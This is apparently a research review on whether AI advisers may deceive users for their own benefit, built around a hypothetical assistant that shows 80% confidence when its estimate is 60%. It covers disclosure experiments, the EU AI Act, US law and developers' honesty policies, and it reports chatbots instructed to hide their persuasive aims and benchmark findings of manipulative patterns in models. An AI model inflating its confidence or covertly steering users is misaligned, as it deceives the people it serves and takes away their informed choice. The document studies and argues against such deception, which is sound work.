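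A user who finds out about the inflated 80% has good reason to stop taking the assistant's figures at face value and to be more careful with other products from the same company. The user can still check the explanation that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin. The healthiest response would be to believe the assistant only where its claims can be checked. But many people consult an adviser because they lack the time or knowledge to check, so they may have to choose between trusting it too much and not using it at all.

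Suppose a journalist reveals the inflated figures when a user is halfway through the 100 questions, and the user leaves. The user forgoes nine extra correct answers because the company tied its good advice to a false number. Someone could use the discovery model to blame the journalist for exposing a helpful deception. But if the company had shown the real 60% from the start, the journalist would have had nothing to reveal, and the user could have kept asking questions.

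## Does telling users remove the benefit?

The company could have avoided exposure by announcing the inflated figures itself, but users might then have lost the extra correct answers. A pattern that works just as well when users know about it doesn't need to be secret. But if the benefit disappears once users are told, it depended on their not knowing, and the company has to defend the secrecy as well as the influence.

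The rice assistant could tell its users any of four things:

- what it is: "I am an AI."
- that it aims to influence them: "I want to convince you that this claim is false."
- its technique: "I show 80% when my estimate is 60%."
- its reason: "People give my estimates too little weight, and a higher figure makes more of them right."

A user who knows only that the adviser is an AI has no reason to doubt the 80% figure. A user who knows the adviser's aim may become wary without knowing how much to discount the figure. A user who knows the technique can correct it exactly.

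### Nudges that people know about

Bovens wrote that nudges work best in the dark, and psychologists have tested this mainly with defaults, options that take effect unless someone changes them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked highly educated volunteers, about 50 years old on average, to complete an imaginary advance directive, which states what treatment someone wants if they are near death and too ill to say. Some forms had answers already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others had answers ticked in favour of comfort. Some volunteers learned about the defaults before they began and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

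For five specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes, people who did not know about the defaults chose comfort 46.9% of the time when it was the default and 30.2% of the time when it was not. This gap was about 17 percentage points, compared with about 10 among people who had been warned. Among those who found out afterwards and then chose again on the blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

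Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the defaults still influenced people who were told about them. But the warning may have removed about two-fifths of the effect, and among people who received it, the default made a statistically significant difference for only one individual treatment, dialysis. These people also learned from the warning that others had the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked answers as a recommendation.

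Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that telling people about a default did not weaken its effect. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 adults at a university. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, 90% of people took whipped cream if it came automatically, and 2% if they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Across four other experiments, the average default effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, which is not a significant difference.

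Their explanation is that people do not know how to resist a default. A default leads people to think first of reasons for keeping what they already have, and learning this does not show them how to stop. Asking people to explain why they preferred one option or the other did weaken the effect.

An influence can still work after disclosure, either because people accept the reasons behind it or because they cannot resist it even when they are aware of it. Secrecy is unnecessary in both cases, but the influence comes close to rational persuasion only in the first.

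Steffel and colleagues also tested the effect of knowing who benefits. People imagined renting a flat and choosing from 14 optional upgrades. When the landlord disclosed how the default was meant to influence them, they chose fewer luxury upgrades (4.9 on average instead of 6.1), whether or not the upgrades were included by default. The disclosure did not have this effect on environmentally friendly upgrades. In another experiment, people who learned about the influence before choosing were more willing to deal with the landlord again than people who learned afterwards (4.71 against 3.95 on a seven-point scale). The difference was smaller but remained when he admitted that he wanted a tax break.

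Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed people's choices slightly more than covert ones did, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this advantage may not be real. Two corrections for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced it to about zero, though a third method raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that included a group with no nudge. Of the 117 results, 103 concern defaults, so they provide little evidence about advice.

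One experiment in this collection compared several ways of disclosing a default. People in a laboratory could pay to take carbon emission permits out of use, and the form suggested a default amount. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect.

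People may not have taken in the disclosures. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in several studies only about half of the participants, or fewer, correctly answered simple comprehension questions. In two experiments, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected, and less than 60% noticed even when a message pointed it out.

Michaelsen adds that a disclosure itself influences people, because they may respond to its tone or to the courtesy of being told. In one study, the disclosure appeared to affect behaviour more than the default itself. But some disclosures do weaken nudges. In an experiment where people could give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, disclosing the default reduced the share who gave from 62% to 50%.

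### Placebos given openly

A placebo may help even patients who know it is one, though doctors long assumed that it works only if the patient believes it is a drug. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to either no treatment or pills openly described as inert. They also told everyone that placebos can produce real improvement. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who did not.

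Cosima Locher and colleagues compared open placebos with deceptive ones in *Is the rationale more important than deception?* (2017). They applied an inert cream to healthy volunteers and tested their response to heat. People who knew the cream was a placebo and heard why it might work rated the pain about the same as people who thought it was a painkiller. Those who knew it was a placebo but heard no explanation rated the pain as worse. The groups did not differ in how much heat they could tolerate.

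This suggests that some benefits people attribute to deception come from an explanation that could be given honestly. But the analogy with advice is limited. Expecting to feel better can be part of feeling better, but expectations about the rice can't destroy the toxin in it. Open placebos also seem to change what people report more than what they can do. The closest parallel in an adviser would be a pattern that makes users feel more certain of their answers, which doesn't help them if the answers are wrong.

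### Labels on AI messages and chatbots

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed each one to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the three groups.

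The label did give people new information. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with almost 95% of those who saw the AI label. But the label made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a logical, factual message may persuade people whoever wrote it, and that the same label might reduce the persuasive effect of a more personal message by more.

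Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. One group saw no disclosure. The second group saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group also learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this, and saw the start of those instructions word for word.

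Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also knew the chatbot's aim and instructions. At least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI, so here the label gave them little new information.

The fuller disclosure made people argue more in their heads against what the chatbot told them and rate it as colder and more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported heavier penalties for it. They were not significantly angrier, and they didn't end the conversation early. The third group learned the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Much of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, and an adviser that had been open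 from the start would have no such instruction to disclose.

In the DISARM experiment, tagging each manipulative reply as it appeared reduced the shift in belief by 78%. This result is only roughly comparable with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, because the DISARM agent had harmful aims and used manipulative tactics. But it is what one would expect if people resist a technique better when they can see it being used.

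A more general warning may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some of the 2,012 participants chose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. One group was explicitly warned about this, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside the promoted items. The researchers suggest people may have noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. After a debriefing about the persuasion, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

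None of these chatbots was meant to make people's judgements more accurate. People who learn that a campaign wants their support have a good reason to resist, but people who learn that an assistant is meant to correct a common mistake may not. The landlord experiments suggest that the motive matters, but they concerned choices about a flat, not beliefs.

### Drivers who know that a signal may be false

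The experiment in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* is closer to the rice company's case, because its deception was meant to help the people it misled. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 drivers turned left across the path of a self-driving car. The car could display an arrow showing whether it would go first or give way. Each driver met the car without a display, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that sometimes misled the driver to make a collision less likely. For example, the car might signal that it would go first and then give way.

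The researchers warned half the drivers that the display might be false. They measured safety as the time between one vehicle leaving the point where the two vehicles' paths crossed and the other reaching it. Among unwarned drivers, this gap averaged 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 seconds with the truthful display and 3.40 seconds with the sometimes deceptive one. Most of the improvement came from having a display at all, and with only 12 drivers in the group, the extra 0.13 seconds could easily be due to chance.

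The warning lowered drivers' trust in both displays. These are average ratings out of 10:

| | Truthful display | Sometimes deceptive display |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Warning that it might deceive | 5.17 | 4.58 |

Warned drivers had about the same safety gap as unwarned drivers when the display might deceive them, and a larger one when it was truthful. So disclosure did not remove the safety benefit, perhaps because wary drivers leave more room. But it did make them slower, as the two vehicles took longer to clear the junction than when the same drivers had no display.

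The equivalent for an AI adviser would be users who avoid mistakes by checking everything, which removes much of the reason to ask it. The warning was also too vague for drivers to know which signals might be false, so they could correct for the deception only by doubting every signal. A notice that the rice assistant "sometimes adjusts its confidence" would leave users in the same position.

### Which patterns should survive disclosure

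Whether a pattern still works after disclosure probably depends on how it persuades. An honest reason should remain fairly effective, because it is still relevant however much the assistant wants to convince the user. For example, reheating does not destroy the toxin, whatever the assistant's motive for saying so. This is a hypothesis, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result counts partly against it, because disclosure halved their chatbot's effect even though it relied on facts and evidence.

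That loss may be partly good judgement, since facts from an advocate are weaker evidence than the same facts from an impartial source. Suppose a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an adviser then offers a fact against it. If an impartial adviser would find such a fact for 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, the user should now be 80% sure that the claim is false. But an adviser that has to argue against the claim whatever the evidence will search harder. If it finds something suitable for 80% of false claims and 60% of true ones, the same fact should leave the user only 57% sure:

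0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57

Disclosure should therefore weaken an adviser's reasons least when users can check them, or when the disclosed aim gives users no cause to suspect that the adviser has left out the other side. The rice explanation meets the first condition because anyone can look up the toxin. Few people could check a series of statistics about tax policy during a short conversation.

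Questions should lose little from disclosure, because users can already see that they are being asked something and any effect comes from their own answers. An open request can change how people decide, as it did when Steffel and colleagues asked people in experiments to explain their preferences. However, the probing questions that Sabouri and colleagues tested did not make people more accurate, so questions of that kind may have no benefit to preserve.

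A reminder, such as "check how long the rice stood at room temperature", draws attention to something the user already accepts as relevant, so knowing its purpose gives them no reason to ignore it. Michaelsen describes two field studies that come close to testing this. Placing healthier food more prominently worked no worse when people knew about it, although nobody in those studies had to judge whether a claim was true.

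Inflated confidence should lose much of its effect once disclosed, because users who know about it can read 80% as 60%. But the number might still influence them. Steffel and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number affects people's estimates even when they know it is irrelevant. If users of the rice assistant still leaned towards 80% after learning what it meant, the pattern would have survived disclosure, like a default that keeps influencing people who know about it.

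The effect of a warning on the planted absurdity is harder to predict. Telling people to expect one might keep them alert if it works by making them check the explanation, but would spoil it if it works by surprise. Comments from the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues suggest another danger, that people who notice an adviser pushing them one way may lean the other way, which is no more accurate than following the adviser. One participant who realised that the misleading hints were "trying to confuse" people reported starting to think that the claim might be true.

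### An experiment that could settle the question

No experiment described here has tested whether a pattern that improves factual judgements still does so when users know about it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people learn beforehand | Advice they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A general description of the adviser | Honest, with no special pattern |
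| Covert | The same general description | The pattern |
| Disclosed | The technique and the reason for it | The pattern |
| Chosen | The technique and the reason for it | The pattern or plain advice, as they prefer |

All four descriptions should be equally long and friendly, so that an effect of length or tone is not mistaken for an effect of disclosure. The researchers would test each pattern separately on 40 claims, half of them true, give every group the same underlying information, and score true and false claims separately.

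People who choose a pattern may differ from those who do not, so the researchers would also explain to the disclosed group that the assignment is random, then ask which kind of advice they would have preferred. They could then compare people who chose the pattern with people who wanted it and received it by chance.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) recommends finding out what people believe about an AI before and during a conversation. Some expect an impartial expert and others a company's salesman, so the same disclosure may surprise one person and confirm what another suspected. Researchers should also check whether people understood the disclosure, but should not exclude those who didn't, because a real product would have such users too.

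The share of the pattern's advantage that survives disclosure would then be:

(disclosed accuracy − plain accuracy) / (covert accuracy − plain accuracy)

If people were right 72% of the time with plain advice, 78% with the covert pattern and 76% with the disclosed one, the disclosed pattern would keep two-thirds of the six-point advantage, and secrecy would add the other two points. This fraction is meaningless if the covert pattern has no advantage over plain advice, which may well be true of several patterns.

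Detecting a two-point difference would take roughly 500 people in each group, even if each person's answers were only weakly related to one another. Sabouri and colleagues had 98 in total. With a smaller study, researchers might find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that disclosure does not reduce the benefit. They should instead decide in advance how large a loss would matter and test whether they can rule out a loss of that size, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did for the AI label.

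The covert group raises an ethical problem that also affects the result. Warning everyone of possible deception in the consent form could make the plain and covert groups suspicious too, just as the warning made drivers doubt a truthful display. Researchers could limit the warning to how the adviser presents its advice and promise participants that nothing in the study concerns their own health or money. Some suspicion would probably remain, and the covert pattern might look weaker than it would in an ordinary product.

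After the last claim, the researchers would explain to everyone what the adviser had done. A week later, they would invite people back to judge new claims with the same adviser, which would now give everyone honest advice. They would record who returned, how often people asked for advice, and whether they followed it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. If the covert group had gained two points in the first session but now ignored more good advice than the others, the researchers could calculate how much of that gain the group had lost after learning what the adviser did.

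## Rules for consent and disclosure in deployed advisers

Even if such an experiment showed that the inflated figure made users more accurate, the company would still need to know whether it is allowed to show customers that figure. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for AI advisers with harmful influence in mind, so the rules are often poorly suited to influence that helps the user.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

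The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of the relevant ban, Article 5(1)(a). It covers companies that supply an AI system and companies that use one, and it applies only when four conditions hold together:

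- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Objective or effect: the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so whether or not anyone meant it to.
- Impaired decision: it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
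- Significant harm: this causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain each condition with examples. In its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission calls them non-binding because authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

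Deliberately inflating a 60% estimate to 80% fits most easily under deceptive techniques. The European Commission defines these as presenting false or misleading information that aims to deceive people, or has that effect, and that influences their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the deception, because a system may learn to deceive in training if doing so improves its performance. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong will often fall outside the definition, especially if its provider has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. An unplanned overconfident tone could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on what the provider did about it.

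The original 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would probably not have covered the inflated figure. Cohen (2023) criticised that draft in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* for covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain groups, such as children and people with disabilities. Cohen argued that the real power of manipulative AI comes from finding and exploiting the weaknesses of individuals. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the final text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

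The second condition is easy to apply here, since the company changed the figure in order to change what people do. The company has more room to argue about the third. The European Commission reads "appreciably" as substantially, and normally judges the effect on an average member of the group concerned. The company could say that one number beside a sound explanation hardly impairs anyone's decision, and that users who end up right have decided better than before. But a correct decision may still be uninformed. According to the Commission, making an informed decision requires knowing the relevant facts, including how the system may be affecting one's behaviour. A user who sees 80% doesn't know the real estimate or why the company changed it.

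### Whether the harm condition lets a helpful deception through

The rice assistant probably does not meet the fourth condition, because a user it wrongly talks out of eating safe rice loses only a meal. The European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold.

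One of the guidelines' examples supports this reading. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, which causes them some stress and discomfort. The European Commission concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The ban therefore does not forbid influence merely because it is covert. Cohen excuses an app with the same goal that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals, because its users know it is trying to influence them, but that reason would not excuse the Commission's chatbot.

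A system can raise average accuracy and still fail, however. An assistant that inflates all its estimates will also show 80% when it is 60% sure that something is safe. Suppose 10,000 people ask such an assistant whether they can take two medicines together. The inflation changes 400 of their decisions, 300 from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong, so the group's accuracy rises by two percentage points. But if 50 of those 100 people now take a dangerous combination, the company has probably caused some of them significant harm.

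The ban's wording makes no exception for a company that protects more people than it hurts, since harm to one person is enough. In the smoking example, the European Commission weighs a benefit against a harm, but both affect the same person. Its list of factors for judging whether harm is significant doesn't include benefits to other users. The Court of Justice might decide otherwise, particularly as the Commission thinks the bans should be interpreted narrowly, but a company that gives advice on medicines would be unwise to rely on that. The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

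Consent can keep a technique outside the ban without any assessment of harm. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. It is not manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely choose it. This exemption would apply to the sparring mode with its planted absurdities, but not to a confidence figure whose inflation must be hidden from users.

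A practice that passes the AI Act's test may still be unlawful under EU consumer law, which, as the European Commission notes, has no threshold of significant harm. Consumer law prohibits misleading practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Renewing a subscription is such a decision, though throwing away rice is not, and people may well renew because the assistant always sounds so sure.

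### What Article 50 requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure whether or not a system is harmful. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, clearly and distinguishably and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the European Commission advises reading that exception narrowly because it deprives people of transparency.

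These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment did not postpone or reword the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, though it did change a later paragraph on codes of practice. The amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, also gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, sound and images. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that this delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people.

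The European Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only a draft and left formal adoption until every language version was ready. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers translations. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

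None of this requires the rice company to disclose its technique. It can announce "I am an AI", show the 80% figure and still comply with Article 50. Its users probably already knew they were talking to an AI, and experiments have found that such labels do little to weaken persuasion. Companies must also tell people when they use emotion recognition, but the Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial images. If an assistant inferred from the content of typed messages that a user was anxious about food, the company would not have to disclose this, even if the assistant then used that anxiety to frighten the user.

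The label does not protect a company from the ban on manipulation either. The European Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour even when they have been given an information notice, and that the ban can still apply if its other conditions are met.

### Deception under American law

In the United States, the main federal rule is much older and more general. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, uses separate tests for the two words:

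- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

A company that deceives people for their own good could answer a charge of unfairness by showing that its users gained more than they lost. But the test for deception does not weigh gains against losses, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A reasonable person would take the 80% as the assistant's real estimate.

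The company's better defence is that the false figure is about rice, not the product it sells. But an adviser's reliability may be what its customers most want to know. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing put its accuracy on general content at 53%. That claim was about the whole product, so the case only indirectly supports the argument against the company in the rice case. The two cases would be much more alike if the company had used the inflated estimates in its advertising.

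State laws on chatbots mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Under a 2024 Utah law, amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose this if a consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

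Neither law requires a company to explain how its chatbot persuades people. A companion app could give a teenager every reminder California requires without mentioning that it is designed to keep users talking. The rice assistant probably doesn't count as a companion under California's law, and in Utah it could truthfully answer that it is an AI and keep inflating its figures.

### Doctors and financial advisers

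Human advisers often owe more than this to the people who consult them. The closest parallel to a company that misleads users for their own good is in medicine, where doctors once routinely withheld bad news. Some still defend a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that would harm the patient. They argue that a frightening disclosure can make someone ill or leave them too distressed to make a decision. Critics reply that doctors are poor judges of who will break down, and that the privilege can easily become a way to keep patients from refusing treatment.

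Nadine Montgomery, whose case the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, was small and had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not consider to be in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

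The court ruled that the obstetrician should have told her. It kept an exception for disclosures that would seriously damage a patient's health, but a doctor may not use it to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. The rice company's reason for hiding the 60% fails that standard, because the company fears that users who know the real figure will eat the rice.

The American Medical Association's code of ethics is stricter still. It holds that, except in emergencies where patients cannot make an informed decision, "withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is ethically unacceptable". It advises doctors to ask patients beforehand how much they want to know, so that doctors can respect a patient's wish not to be told something. The code allows placebos if the patient has agreed to their use, and the doctor need not say which treatment is the placebo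 or when it will be given.

Financial advice is a useful comparison because courts have ruled on disclosure in cases where the advice may have been good. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled on a firm, Capital Gains Research Bureau, that bought shares shortly before recommending them to its subscribers and sold them once the price had risen. The court held that the firm had to disclose this practice, and that the regulator did not need to show that the firm had meant to injure its clients or that they had lost money. Clients were entitled to judge for themselves whether the advice served their interests or the firm's.

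That ruling concerns a conflict of interest, which a benevolent rice company might not have. But the company gains when its assistant seems more certain than its competitors' assistants. The European Commission notes that people who sell insurance in the EU must act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests, so good results alone would not satisfy that rule.

These duties apply to licensed people and regulated firms, and do not automatically bind a company that sells a general assistant. But they show that two professions with long experience of paternalism and self-interest do not use harm as the only test. It would be odd if patients could expect an honest estimate from a doctor but not from a machine that the doctor's hospital had licensed.

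### What the model developers' own policies forbid

Many companies that offer an AI adviser build it on another firm's model, and that firm may have its own rules about deception. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes close to forbidding covert influence itself. It says Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", which rules out white lies and misleading true statements. Claude should also be calibrated in its confidence and avoid techniques that bypass people's rational agency. The constitution's rule of thumb is close to the publicity test: if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

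These instructions apply whether or not the user suffers harm. A narrower passage bars businesses from making Claude manipulate their users against the users' interests. If the rice company asked Claude to overstate its confidence for the users' benefit, that passage alone might not rule it out, but the general rule on honesty would.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, reaches a similar result in a different way. It bars the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This rule fits the rice company poorly, because the agenda is the company's and is supposed to be kind. The Model Spec's honesty rule fits better. By default, the assistant should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially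 change their understanding. Users can lift this rule with an explicit instruction, as they would to play a bluffing game.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra precautions before the company releases a model. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as the likely result. A small deception, such as an inflated estimate, would fall far below this threshold, and the framework does not set rules for how a model should behave in ordinary conversation.

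Even the strictest of these policies covers only the model's output, not what the user sees. Claude or one of OpenAI's models could honestly report 60%, and the rice company's software could change this to 80% before the user saw it. The model's output would still comply with the policy. Only the developer's contract with the rice company could forbid the change, and the developer would have trouble detecting a breach. The European Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use, but the rice assistant probably does not break the ban, so that exclusion would not cover it.

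Models do not always follow the published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models to test for six kinds of manipulative design, including flattery and efforts to keep the user talking. On average, 48% of the replies showed the pattern being tested for. The models in both tests are now old, and neither test was about influence that helps the user. The results are still a reason for a company to test its adviser itself instead of trusting the developer's document.

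### A protocol for deployers

Suppose the rice company wants to use a persuasion pattern responsibly. It has two candidates, the inflated figures and the planted absurdities. It could proceed as follows:

1. Try the honest alternative first. The company writes the best plain answer it can, with the real 60%. If this works about as well as the patterns do, it can stop here.
2. Name the technique. It describes each remaining pattern in one sentence that a user could understand, along with its purpose and who benefits. The inflated figures go no further, because they cannot survive an honest description. "Some explanations contain a deliberate absurdity for you to find" still leaves the user something to do.
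3. Offer an opt-in and an off switch. The absurdities appear only in the sparring mode, which is off until the user turns it on and unavailable for medicines and emergencies. The ordinary assistant must be just as fast and well informed.
4. Test it on balanced tasks. Volunteers judge equal numbers of true and false claims, with the honest answer or with the mode, and the company reports the results for true and false claims separately.
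5. Keep a log. For each answer, it records the model's original estimate, the figure on the screen, any planted absurdity and whether the user saw the correction.
6. Get an independent review. Someone outside the product team, with no stake in its success, checks the test data and a sample of the logs, and has the power to switch the mode off.
7. Tell users afterwards. The assistant corrects each absurdity before the session ends, and the user can later look up everything the mode did.

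The fourth step can change the decision. In a hypothetical test, volunteers judge 100 true and 100 false claims. With honest explanations, they judge 78 of the true claims and 74 of the false ones correctly, or 76% overall. With planted absurdities, they judge 70 and 86 correctly, or 78% overall. The mode seems to help, and people have become somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones.

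In everyday use, though, perhaps 80% of the claims that users ask about are true. Users would then judge 77.2% of claims correctly with honest explanations but only 73.2% with the mode, because they would reject so many true claims. On these figures, the company could offer the mode for practice sessions in which half the claims are false, where it brings a small gain, but should not switch it on when someone is making a real decision about the food in their fridge.

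The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and the European Commission explicitly allows experiments at that stage with techniques that the ban might cover in a consumer product. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the company should run this test on volunteers who know they are in a study rather than try out different versions on its customers.

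*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs to show how ethical requirements can conflict, since logs improve accountability but endanger privacy. Questions about food and medicines can reveal a good deal about someone's health. The company can reduce the risk by storing the figures and a code for the pattern instead of the conversation, and by deleting the records after a fixed period. A reviewer who needs to read whole conversations could ask some users for permission.

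The review is the step that a company can most easily turn into a formality. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge the criticism that ethics checklists encourage people to tick boxes and then assume they have complied. Their training materials include a measure that goes further, in which an organisation responds to unacceptable manipulation by taking corrective action, redesigning the system or restricting its use. In the rice company's case, the reviewer should be able to demand all of these, and the company should publish how often the reviewer does so.

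### Cost, warning fatigue and unreliable detection

Small companies may object that they cannot afford these requirements. Comparing two versions with 500 volunteers in each group, at €8 a head, costs €8,000 before analysis and review, which is a lot for a firm with three employees. But a company faces most of the cost only if it wants to use a special pattern. A firm that shows its real estimates and explains them can stop after the first step, though it should still check how often its answers are right. If a benefit is too small to justify paying for the test, the company has little basis for claiming that the benefit exists.

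A second worry is that people stop reading warnings they see often, as they may with cookie notices. In studies of disclosed nudges, participants often failed to take in the disclosure. If an assistant opened every answer with a paragraph about persuasion, users would soon learn to skip it.

The protocol avoids most of this by making honesty the default, which needs no warning. Users see the description of the sparring mode only when they turn it on, which is when they have a reason to read it. The company can also check whether the description works by asking new users of the mode what it does. If a third of them can't say that some explanations contain deliberate nonsense, the company should rewrite the description before it counts their clicks as consent. Some users will still choose the mode without much thought, so the corrections and the off switch have to be easy to find.

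The objection about detection is harder to answer. In the DISARM study, human judges and a language model hardly agreed on which tactics a chatbot had used, so a company cannot simply install a detector and remove whatever it flags. Unreliable detection matters less for patterns the company added itself, because it knows where it put the absurdities and its logs contain both the 60% and the 80% figures.

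The main problem is patterns that the model picked up in training. One of these is overconfidence, which a company can check for without judging the assistant's wording. Of 1,000 answers given with 80% confidence, about 800 should be right. If only 640 are, the assistant is overconfident, whatever the cause. The company needs questions with known answers for this check, and it should test each subject separately, because an assistant that is underconfident about history and overconfident about food may look well calibrated on average.

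This check would miss flattery, selective emphasis and needless detail about the symptoms of food poisoning. To catch these, the company has to compare what people believe and do after different versions of the answer, and have several people read samples of the conversations. The readers will disagree about some conversations, but the company can still act on the clear cases. For the others, it can ask whether plainer wording would have served the user just as well.
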